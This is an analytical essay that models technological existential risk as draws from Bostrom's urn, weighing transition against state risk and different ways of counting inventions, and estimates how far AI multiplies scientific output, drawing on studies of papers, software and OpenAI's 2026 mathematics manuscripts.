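Bostrom describes civilization's vulnerabilities in much the same way. In his "easy nukes" scenario, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion. It closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when people lose the technology needed to cause the explosion. If neither happens, the vulnerability is permanent.

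The number of draws can only increase, but the number of open vulnerabilities can fall. This matters because some dangers come from making a discovery and others come from living with it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls the first transition risk and the second state risk.

Nuclear history contains both kinds of risk. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them. If the calculations had been wrong, the test would have killed everyone. The danger ended with the test, so it was a transition risk, which fits the picture of drawing a ball well.

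The Cuban missile crisis came seventeen years later. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's belief that it had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. Whatever the probability was, this was a state risk, because it came from two governments having large arsenals and a quarrel, and they could have had another crisis the following year without inventing anything.

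A hazard per draw can include state risk if we multiply the yearly hazard by the number of years the vulnerability stays open. A capability that carries a 0.1% risk each year for 30 years has a hazard of about 3% per draw. The hazard would be about 6% if protection took 60 years to arrive, so it isn't a fixed property of the ball.

State risk also makes the clean record less reassuring. People have lived with nuclear weapons for over eighty years, but a capability reached last month has no such history. The fact that a thousand earlier capabilities turned out fine is weak evidence about how dangerous it will be to live with this one for decades.

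### If each step carries a risk

The purest model of transition risk is the "Russian roulette" model in *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013; final version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2016). In each period, one generation decides whether to do research. Research has a small probability, π, of causing a disaster that kills the generation; otherwise, it raises consumption by a fraction g. If the generation does no research, its consumption stays the same and it faces no risk.

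Research is worth the risk, to a close approximation, when

g > π/(1 − π) × (value of a period of life / consumption in that period)

Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. A generation should do research as long as it values a period of life at less than about 20 times what it consumes in that period. On standard assumptions, people value their lives more highly relative to consumption as they get richer, so eventually another 2% isn't worth the risk and research stops.

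Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in this model, the speed of research before the stopping point has no effect on the total risk. Suppose fifty experiments remain, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 4.9%, whether people run them over fifty years or five. The yearly risk is about ten times as high at the faster pace, but it lasts a tenth as long.

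Even if AI multiplies the draws per year by ten and the hazard per draw stays constant, the total risk need not increase tenfold. The same risk may just come sooner, which would still matter a great deal to people who would otherwise have died of old age before the disaster. AI would raise the total risk if it led people to run experiments they would never have reached without it, or to run the same experiments less carefully.

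### If the danger remains afterwards

State risk gives very different results, because stopping all research leaves the world in a dangerous state indefinitely. If a standing capability carries a 0.1% risk of disaster each year, the chance of disaster in the thousand years after research stops is 63%.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, objected that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard should fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. This would be right if all the danger came from new inventions, but existing nuclear missiles would remain after research stopped.

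Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both possibilities with one formula. Leaving out the effect of safety policy, it is

risk per year = constant × A^α × (speed of progress)^ζ

A is the level of technology, and α determines how quickly danger rises with it. The exponent ζ determines how strongly danger depends on the speed of technological advance. If technology advances ten times as fast, people spend a tenth as long at each level, so we divide the yearly risk by ten to find how the total changes.

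| ζ | Source of the danger | Yearly risk at ten times the speed | Total risk of getting from one level to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Living at a given level of technology | Unchanged | One tenth |
| 1 | Steps that are equally risky at any speed | Ten times | Unchanged |
| 2 | Steps that are riskier when taken quickly | A hundred times | Ten times |

(For large risks, "total risk" here means the yearly risks added together, which can exceed 100%.)

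Nobody has measured ζ for technology as a whole, and it may differ between fields. Some precautions work for any number of experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which reduces the risk from every relevant experiment by the same proportion. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and if experiments multiply faster than the supply of equipment and competent inspectors, ζ could well be above 1.

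When both types of risk are present, there can be a safest speed. Suppose that reaching some level of technology at today's pace carries a 4% state risk and a 1% transition risk, with ζ = 2 for the transition risk. Going twice as fast halves the 4% and doubles the 1%, so the total falls from 5% to 4%. Going ten times as fast gives 0.4% and 10%, for a total of 10.4%. More generally, a revised version of the paper, in a passage quoted by *Strategy* (2026), says that if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate "may easily be high".

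### Reaching a dangerous capability sooner

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, works out the harm from reaching one dangerous capability sooner. In his model, science eventually crosses a threshold beyond which small groups or individuals can use engineered viruses to kill on a large scale. In the period that follows, which he calls the "time of perils", everyone has an extra chance d of dying from such an attack each year. In terms of the urn, crossing the threshold is one draw, and the danger then accumulates year by year.

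If nothing else changes, speeding science up by one year adds one year of danger. If d is 0.1%, reaching the threshold ten years sooner adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of dying this way.

Clancy thinks faster science can still be good overall because it also makes people richer and healthier. In his simplest version, a parent considers whether to delay science by a year for the sake of a child and a grandchild. Without the delay, each of them faces an extra year of danger, which reduces the value of their life by a fraction d. A year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health, but its benefits arrive too late to help the child. The harms equal the benefits when d is half of 0.386%, or about 0.2% a year. Clancy's preferred model puts this break-even point at 0.12%, and he thinks values of d from 0.002% to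 0.04% best match the available forecasts, so the benefits comfortably exceed the harms. His conclusion becomes much less certain if the disaster could end civilization, since that would also destroy whatever value the distant future holds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that also starts from a 0.1% yearly risk, but in which jumping ten years ahead makes people safer. They suppose that the risk is rising by 2% a year and that the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. The jump removes ten years of risk and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

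The two results have opposite signs because they rest on different assumptions about when the danger ends. Starting the danger earlier without changing when it ends adds years of risk, while jumping the whole world forward removes some. The next table uses a made-up timeline in which the capability arrives in year 20 and protection against it arrives in year 50, with a 0.1% risk in each year between.

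| What happens | Years of danger | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original timeline | 20 to 50 | 3.0% |
| Capability arrives ten years sooner | 10 to 50 | 3.9% |
| Both arrive ten years sooner | 10 to 40 | 3.0% |
| All research goes twice as fast from the start | 10 to 25 | 1.5% |
| Only protection arrives ten years sooner | 20 to 40 | 2.0% |

A tenfold increase in new capabilities per year could raise or lower the total risk, depending on how many of them are protective and how quickly people put them to use.

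Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect protection to come sooner. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk can then rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous on its own, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive earlier.

This makes the big assumption that governments respond sensibly to the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that people might fail to coordinate, or that developers might lock in an advanced AI system's values before anyone realises that growth is making extinction more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

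Clancy's report gives weak evidence that dangerous periods end. He used forecasts from a tournament on existential risk to estimate the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of the world's population. The subject experts' forecasts imply 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% a year after that. This fits a vulnerability that opens and then mostly closes. But only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, and the generalist forecasters expected hardly any change. We also can't tell from the forecasts whether faster science would bring the decline forward.

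Faster technological progress can be disastrous if safety measures don't speed up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a model in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. The yearly risk is (1 + t)^k divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and a higher k means dangerous technology advances faster. With k at 0.5, the risk falls fast enough to leave a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. With k at 1.5, the yearly risk still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the chance of surviving forever is zero.

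## Counting new design spaces

One discovery often makes several capabilities reachable, as fission did for reactors, bombs and medical isotopes. These count as three draws if each capability is a draw, but as only one, the discovery itself, if each design space is a draw.

### The case for design spaces

A new design space is the natural unit for anyone who takes seriously Bostrom's idea that strings connect the balls. If pulling one string brings out ten balls, the number of strings pulled is more informative than the number of balls drawn.

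The biologist Stuart Kauffman gives a reason to expect strings. He uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. When something new appears, other things that were two steps away become one step away. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of sharing videos online, which was impossible when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Faster connections made that and many other things possible.

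The economist Brian Arthur describes technology in a similar way. Engineers build new technologies from existing components, and each new technology can become a component of others. Most inventions add little to what people can build next, but a few add a great deal. For example, a person must know about fission to predict any fission bomb, but can then predict that better ones are possible. On this view, the real surprises come when a new design space opens, so each opening counts as one draw.

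Discoveries inside a closed space also run out. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) models an explorer who uses a machine to search a fixed set of things. New finds come quickly at first, then slow down as the machine turns up more things the explorer already knows. Counts of known mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets have levelled off in roughly this way. If every design space were like this, only opening new spaces could keep up the supply of new balls.

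### An urn that grows

Tria and colleagues turned the adjacent possible into a model called the urn with triggering. Each colour stands for a different thing, such as a word, a song or an invention. Every turn has up to three steps.

1. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
2. Put it back, along with ρ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

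The second step represents people reusing what they know, and the third represents the adjacent possible. These balls, unlike Bostrom's, go back into the urn because people can use the same invention many times.

Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of different colours, ρ is 4 and ν is 2. The first ball drawn is red. It goes back with four more red balls and three balls of different colours not yet in the urn, so the urn now holds 17 balls, 12 of them in colours that nobody has drawn. The chance that the second ball is one of these 12 is 12/17, or 71%. If the second ball is also red, four more red balls go in, and the chance of drawing a new colour on the third draw falls to 12/21, or 57%.

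In general, with N₀ balls at the start, D colours drawn so far and t draws made,

chance that the next colour is new = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

When ν is smaller than ρ, familiar balls gradually crowd out new ones, and after many draws the number of distinct colours grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). When ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to t.

In the example, ν/ρ is 0.5, so multiplying the total number of draws by 100 gives only ten times as many colours. By then, each draw is a tenth as likely as before to produce a new colour.

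The estimated risk depends heavily on whether every draw counts or only new colours do. Suppose that AI lets people make nine times as many draws in the next few decades as in all of history. If every draw counts, the future-to-past ratio is 9, and Laplace's rule gives a 90% chance of a black ball. If only new colours count, the total number of colours grows 3.2-fold, the ratio is about 2.2, and the chance is 68%.

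Nobody knows the right exponent for inventions. For everyday novelties, Tria and colleagues measured exponents from 0.45 for new words in books to 0.78 for new tags on the website del.icio.us. At those values, a hundredfold increase in draws gives 8 to 36 times as many distinct things.

In the basic model, every new colour adds the same number of further colours to the urn, but the argument for counting design spaces assumes that a few discoveries are far more fertile than the rest. Tria and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by letting ρ and ν vary at random, in one case with occasional enormous values, and found that the growth law still held. So a few very fertile discoveries are compatible with steady growth in the total.

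In a second version of the model, colours that enter the urn together are labelled as a family, and each draw makes the next more likely to come from the same family or a closely related one, because unrelated balls get a lower weight, η. In one simulation with ρ = 8, ν = 10 and η = 0.3, the number of colours grew as the number of draws to the power 0.375, so a hundredfold increase in draws gives less than six times as many colours. Without the preference for relatives, the number of colours would have grown in proportion to the number of draws. Tria and colleagues found similar clustering in Wikipedia edits and in people's music listening, where related items occurred closer together than in randomly shuffled sequences. If AI keeps researchers near familiar topics, it could add many draws without opening many new spaces.

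An older model by Fred Hoppe also lets new colours enter an urn, but as *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) points out, one novelty in Hoppe's urn does not make another more likely. Marengo and Zeppini, in *The arrival of the new*, show that the expected number of colours grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, as the number of patents does in Kortum's model. Going from 10,000 draws to a million adds about five colours to Hoppe's urn, but multiplies the number of colours by ten in the urn with triggering when ν/ρ is 0.5.

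Laplace's rule is only a rough guide to an urn with triggering. The rule assumes exchangeable draws, and *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that the draws in this model are generally not exchangeable. A colour can't come out before the discovery that puts it in the urn. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) describes a special version with exchangeable draws, but no one has shown that real invention follows it.

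### Explosive growth

Kauffman has also helped develop a model in which invention speeds up without limit. In Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, any group of existing items can combine to produce a new one. A group of i items does so at a rate of Pα^i, where P and α are constants and α is small, so large groups rarely succeed. But the number of groups doubles with each new item. With n items, the total rate of invention is

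P × ((1 + α)^n − 1)

Steel and colleagues work through a case that starts with ten items, with α = 0.01 and P = 1. The first new item takes almost ten units of time to appear, on average. The number of items becomes infinite after an average of 241.73 units. Reaching 100 items takes about 195 of those units, and infinitely many more items appear in the last 47.

Items can also disappear, as harness shops did after the invention of the car. Steel and colleagues prove that the process must then either die out or explode. They ran ten simulations in which each item had about a 1% chance of disappearing per unit of time. Three died out and seven exploded.

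With any fixed hazard per item, the explosion makes a black ball certain. But nobody can make infinitely many inventions, so the model has to fail at some point. Weitzman argued that people have the resources to test only so many ideas. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) suggests another limit, that people stop combining old inventions as they become obsolete.

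Whether growth explodes depends on how quickly old inventions lose their usefulness. If usefulness fades exponentially, growth looks explosive at first but eventually becomes linear. If it fades more slowly, as a power law with exponent γ, growth can still explode when each new invention combines more than 1/(1 − γ) earlier ones. For inventions made from pairs, this means γ has to be below 0.5.

Before adding obsolescence, Solé and colleagues fitted a simple explosive curve to American patents, which predicted infinitely many patents in 2027. On that curve, patents per year would rise about 49-fold between 2019 and 2026, from the actual 390,000 to some 19 million, which is hard to believe. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to decide which part of the patent record to fit, because patent office policies cause some of the rapid changes.

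### New combinations and new classes in American patents

The patent record allows a more direct comparison between new components and new combinations. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) stud
ied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that examiners assign to the technologies that make each invention new. There are about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. One code covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing.

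Seventy-seven percent of all the patents combine at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% more recently. About 60% of new patents use a combination of codes that no earlier patent used, and this rate has stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries.

Until about 1870, codes, combinations and patents all grew at similar rates. After that, the growth of codes slowed sharply, while combinations kept pace with patents. Inventors had already used about 150,000 of the codes by the late nineteenth century, and just over a century of further invention, including computers and genetic engineering, added only about 11,000.

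In the urn model with triggering, combinations behave as if ν were larger than ρ, because their number grows in proportion to the number of patents. Codes behave as if nearly all the balls in the urn were of familiar colours. Both patterns come from the same patents, so we can't tell from the data which regime invention is in until we decide what counts as a colour.

The choice of what to count also changes the estimated risk. More than half of all American patents date from after 1980, so about half the combinations do too. Someone in 1980 who treated each new combination as a draw would have estimated at least a 50% chance of a black ball by 2010. Someone in the late nineteenth century who treated each new code as a draw, and correctly predicted 11,000 more codes, would have estimated about a 7% chance over a period roughly four times as long.

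However, part of the slowdown in new codes may come from hindsight. When examiners create a code, they apply it to every earlier patent that used the same technology, so a code created in 1990 can have a first use in 1880. This is a sensible way to date a draw, because it records when somebody first had the technology, but it moves codes into the past. Some of the newest technologies may also lack codes because examiners haven't recognized them yet.

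Most codes are also far too narrow to be design spaces. The 474 classes are closer, but Youn and colleagues don't say when each class first appeared, so they give us the total but not the rate at which new classes appeared.

### General purpose technologies

Economists call technologies that open very large design spaces "general purpose technologies". Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define them as technologies that people use across most of the economy, that keep improving, and that lead to many further inventions. Electricity is a clear example, because computers, lasers and the internet all depend on it. A felt-tip pen has many uses too, but it doesn't qualify because it has close substitutes.

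*Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 general purpose technologies from the last 10,000 years, beginning with the domestication of plants and ending with nanotechnology. The list also includes bronze, writing, the three-masted sailing ship, the factory system and biotechnology. Ten of the 24 had arrived by the sixteenth century, and seven arrived in the twentieth.

The list includes neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power. This is reasonable for a history of economic growth, because few industries use nuclear technology directly. But it means Bostrom's leading example, nuclear weapons, doesn't count as a draw. The economist Vernon Ruttan did include nuclear energy among six general purpose technologies that American military spending had helped develop. A list for the urn model would have to include technologies that are very destructive but not economically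 useful.

None of the 24 technologies has been a black ball, so the rule of succession gives a 1 in 26 chance, or about 3.8%, that the next one will be. If seven more arrive in the next century, as in the last one, the chance that at least one is a black ball is 7/32, or 22%. If they arrive at the average rate of the last 10,000 years, which is about one every four centuries, the chance for the century is about 1%.

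The result for the next draw depends heavily on how broad the spaces are.

| What counts as a design space | Clean draws so far | Chance that the next draw is a black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and information technology only | 3 | 20% |
| The 24 technologies listed by Lipsey and colleagues | 24 | 3.8% |
| American patent classes | 474 | 0.2% |
| American patent codes | about 161,000 | 0.0006% |

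These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, because people open narrow spaces more often than broad ones. But the counts grow at different rates, so the choice of unit affects the estimated risk more than a choice between months and years would. If another 11,000 patent codes take a little over a century to appear, the risk over that period is about 6%, compared with 22% over a century in which seven general purpose technologies appear.

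Such a small count also makes the clean record weak evidence. If each new design space had a 10% chance of containing a black ball that people would go on to find, 24 clean draws would happen about 8% of the time, which is some reason to doubt that the chance is that high. If the chance were 3%, 24 clean draws would happen 48% of the time, so the record would be unremarkable. Yet at seven new spaces a century, a 3% chance per space gives a 19% risk per century. People who count design spaces must therefore rely mostly on their prior, whereas people who count papers have tens of millions of clean draws as evidence.

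### Spaces without agreed borders

The most obvious problem with the list of 24 is that somebody else would have made a different one. Joel Mokyr (2006), an economic historian who reviewed *Economic Transformations*, asked why it includes the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball bearing. The screw, which works with almost any machine, is missing too. Mokyr also wondered whether factory production is specific enough to be a technique.

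Bekar and colleagues accept that some cases will always be borderline. They compare general purpose technologies to monopolies and oligopolies, which are useful categories even though the number of firms in an industry varies continuously. They count lasers as a general purpose technology, although lasers are not among the original 24. Some other economists recognize only two or three general purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution.

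Economists can use the category to explain growth without settling whether it includes the screw, but its fuzzy borders matter more in the urn model. Adding the screw, the lever, the pulley and the ball bearing to the clean record would lower the estimated chance that the next space is a black ball from 3.8% to 3.3%, even though we would have learned nothing new about the world.

American patent law limits a patent to one invention made of closely related parts, so, as Youn and colleagues explain, inventors can't patent a jet engine as a whole and instead patent its components separately. A researcher using patent records to count jet engines as one design space would still have to decide which patents belonged to it.

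### Spaces recognized only afterwards

People often learn that they have opened a large design space only after others have started to fill it. Bekar and colleagues say that computers and the internet both surprised people by becoming general purpose technologies. The electronic computer clearly wasn't one in 1950 and clearly was in 1990, but they see no clear point at which it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells have much of the same potential but have so far been too inefficient to realise it.

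Occasionally, as with fission, it is clear early on that a discovery could open a large design space. Bekar and colleagues think this was also true of biotechnology and nanotechnology. But an estimate of future risk needs a reasonably complete count of recent draws, and any list for the last few decades is partly a forecast. If two discoveries from the 2020s turn out to have opened large spaces, we have already made those draws without knowing it, and without knowing whether they were clean.

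Starting the count late would make this worse. Omitting two unrecognized spaces would barely change the estimated rate over 10,000 years of history, but it could greatly change the estimate for the current decade.

### Vaccines and weapons in the same space

A design space can contain both vaccines and weapons, so it doesn't have a single colour. Calling the whole space gray would hide the most important difference, which is between its beneficial and harmful designs.

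The risk from a design space also depends on how much of it people explore. Suppose a new space contains 1,000 possible inventions, one of which is a black ball, and people explore it at random. They have a 1% chance of finding the black ball if they try ten inventions and a 50% chance if they try 500. AI could therefore raise the risk by searching existing spaces more thoroughly, even if the number of new spaces stayed the same.

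Researchers can choose which parts of a design space to explore, for example by working on vaccines first and leaving the most dangerous parts alone. This choice is important for safety, but it comes after the draw, so it doesn't affect the count of design spaces.

### Biotechnology and AI-based protein design

Biotechnology is a good test of the borders because experts agree that it is a major design space but disagree about what opened it. Lipsey and colleagues date its beginning to a series of inventions that turned an understanding of the genetic code into a practical technology. Researchers discovered enzymes that cut DNA at chosen places, then found a way to sort the pieces, and then learned to join them, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Feldman and Yoon treat recombinant DNA alone as the general purpose technology.

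That gives one draw if we count the whole of biotechnology, one draw with a later date if we count recombinant DNA, and three if we count each enabling invention. The patent record doesn't help much, because its codes don't show that recombinant DNA opened a vast new space. Youn and colleagues report that the patent on recombinant DNA, one of the most important in biology, combines 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class, which suggests that it mostly brought together closely related technologies.

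AI-based protein design raises the same question today. A design system does the reverse of what AlphaFold does. It starts with a desired shape or function and proposes a protein to match. Proteins include enzymes, some very powerful poisons, and the active ingredients of many vaccines, so the range of possible inventions is wide.

Bekar and colleagues treat a general purpose technology as a growing body of knowledge, so they would probably regard protein design as a later part of biotechnology and count no new draws. Someone who thinks protein design reaches proteins that biologists could not have found otherwise would count one. That depends on whether the older method, altering natural proteins by trial and error, is a close substitute. Someone else might count three draws by treating enzymes, vaccines and poisons as separate spaces.

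After 24 draws without a black ball, Laplace's rule gives a 0% chance of one from protein design if the field counts as no draws, 3.8% if it counts as one and 10.7% if it counts as three, even though the software and the proteins are the same in each case.

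## How much AI multiplies each count

Several studies have measured how much more people produce with AI, and their results range from no increase to almost four times as much, largely because they count different things. Most of the figures are for individual scientists or programmers, so they need converting before they can be applied to the world's total number of draws.

### Papers per scientist

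Hao and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), analysed 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't. They also received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

This doesn't show that AI triples anyone's output, because scientists who take up new tools may already have been more productive, or had more money and collaborators. Even if AI caused the whole difference, its effect on the world's output would depend on how many scientists use it. Output would rise by a factor of 1.2 if a tenth of them did, and would double if half did.

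Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, addressed the problem of comparing different people by following the same authors over time, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). As the 2025 version in *Science* explains, they identified each author's first manuscript with statistical signs of help from a language model. They then compared how often that author submitted manuscripts before and after, with similar authors who had not adopted language models as a control group.

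Adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. That is a multiplier of 1.24 to 1.89, well below the 3.02 from the simpler comparison. It could still be too high, because authors with several half-finished manuscripts have more reason to try a language model at that point.

The extra papers may also have less substance. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models reversed the usual relation between complex writing and quality, which led to an influx of manuscripts with sophisticated prose and disappointing substance. If a draw has to be a discovery, not just a paper, a 50% rise in papers of this kind increases the number of draws by much less than 50%.

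### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. On 21 September, OpenAI had written in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new model it began training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

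OpenAI published 722 AI-generated math manuscripts, but that count overstates the number of results. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

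Mathematicians also had to check whether the proofs were right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw all three, because two of them relied on a construction from the third. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had repaired another 14 proofs within four days, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

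About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The release can therefore be counted in several quite different ways.

| What counts as one draw | Draws in the October release |
|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 |
| A manuscript that survived the first day | 719 |
| A problem with some claimed result | 372 |
| A problem that OpenAI claims to have solved completely | about 234 |
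| A problem with a complete proof in Lean | about 156 |

Even 156 may not be quite right. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for these results. A related problem turned up in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

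The uncertainty shrank only a little over the following weeks. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%. It quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors.

To turn any of these counts into a multiplier, we would need to know how many comparable problems people would have solved without AI. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes the closest thing to a baseline, a ranking that the commentator Will Depue got by asking two AI models to rank the mathematical discoveries of the last three years. In one model's top 100, 87 came from AI systems, including 59 from the October release. If the other 13 are what human mathematicians would have produced without AI, AI multiplied the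 number of top results by about 8.

This evidence is weak because an AI model chose the list, and the 100 places limit how many human discoveries could appear on it. People might also have solved some of the 87 problems if AI had not solved them first. But most of the AI results came at the end of the three years, so an average over the whole period understates the latest pace.

An eightfold rise in mathematics draws also raises the total across science by much less than eightfold. If mathematics makes up 2% of the world's draws, the total increases by 14%.

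### Software written, released and used

Software is the only field where one study follows output from first draft to final use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on which AI tools more than 100,000 developers used with those developers' records on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They counted commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program.

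Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. With interactive coding agents, the cumulative increase was 140%, and with agents that work on their own it reached 180%, or 2.8 times as many commits as before. *Code vs. ship* (Robeco, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports that developers wrote or edited nearly 300% more code files but released only 30% more software products.

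Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. So the multiplier from AI coding tools is nearly 4 if we count files, 2.8 if we count commits, 1.3 if we count releases and 1 if we count use.

They attribute the falling numbers to weak links. People have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and AI has not made them 2.8 times as fast. For example, suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases come 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would come only 1.6 times as fast.

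A release is the closest of these to an invention, so 1.3 is the best figure for inventions. It is still generous, because many releases only fix bugs or copy an existing product. Usage is probably too strict a test. People have limited time to spend on apps, so a good new app may just replace an old one. A program for attacking power stations could also be dangerous without being popular.

### Capabilities of AI and capabilities of the world

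Many numbers that look like multipliers for capabilities measure the abilities of AI systems themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, combines AI models' scores on many tests. A model can score higher on the index by learning to do things people could already do. That may make some of those things cheaper, but it doesn't add to the list of things that somebody in the world can do.

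PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, is an extreme case. The best system in the original study completed 21% of the component tasks. A perfect score would have shown impressive research skills but produced no new discoveries, because the papers already existed.

Success rates have a different weakness, because they can fall even when the number of draws rises greatly. In the October evaluation, OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. But a model that solves 45% of 20 problems makes only nine discoveries, compared with about 360 for one that solves 9% of 4,000.

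Anthropic examined the pace of AI development in September 2026 and found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI. This is closer to the quantity we need than test scores are, because it concerns progress, but it covers only one field.

The October mathematics results suggest that discoveries can be slow to turn into capabilities. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history, but added on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. By Aaronson's formula, ignoring constant factors, the new method would save about one step in three trillion on a billion data points.

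Another result is a new method for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing. The work grows as the size of the grid raised to a power, and the new method lowers that power from about 2.37 to 2.25. thezvi quotes a commenter who had not found a case where the method was faster in practice.

Someone who counts capabilities would therefore count no draws from the October release so far. Aaronson is confident that some will come later. He expects mathematicians to do many new things, some of them practical, once they understand the new ideas.

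### Breadth and new fields

AI may reduce the number of new design spaces even as it increases the number of papers. Hao and colleagues found that research using AI concentrates on the areas richest in data, which narrows the collective focus of science. They also found that papers that used AI prompted less follow-on work. They conclude that AI tools tend to automate established fields rather than explore new ones.

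In contrast, the later study *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty, including one for unusual combinations of earlier work. Other researchers also cited these papers more, in both the short and the long run. The gains depended heavily on how researchers used AI, and were large when they adapted it to the problems of their own field. The study suggests that adapting AI this way can change the field's concepts.

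Both findings can be true. Suppose ten chemists work on ten old topics, and then all ten move to the same new topic because it has a good dataset. Each of their papers is more novel than before, but the group now covers one topic instead of ten. Neither study shows whether the topics researchers moved to were already open, which matters for counting design spaces. Both studies also show only an association, so the researchers who take up AI may already have differed from the rest.

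Documented cases of AI opening a field are hard to find. The best candidate is from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that this has already inspired further developments in both subjects. But the company has an interest in the claim, and a few follow-up papers are much less than a new family of inventions.

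A result from late October might matter more. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds up, computer scientists may start looking for fast methods they had assumed were impossible, and that search could open a design space. It is too early to tell, as it was with the computer in 1950.

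### Deducting duplicates

Some of the extra output repeats work that already exists or that somebody else has just done. If AI raises gross output by a factor of M and a share d of the additional output is repetition, then

net multiplier = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − d)

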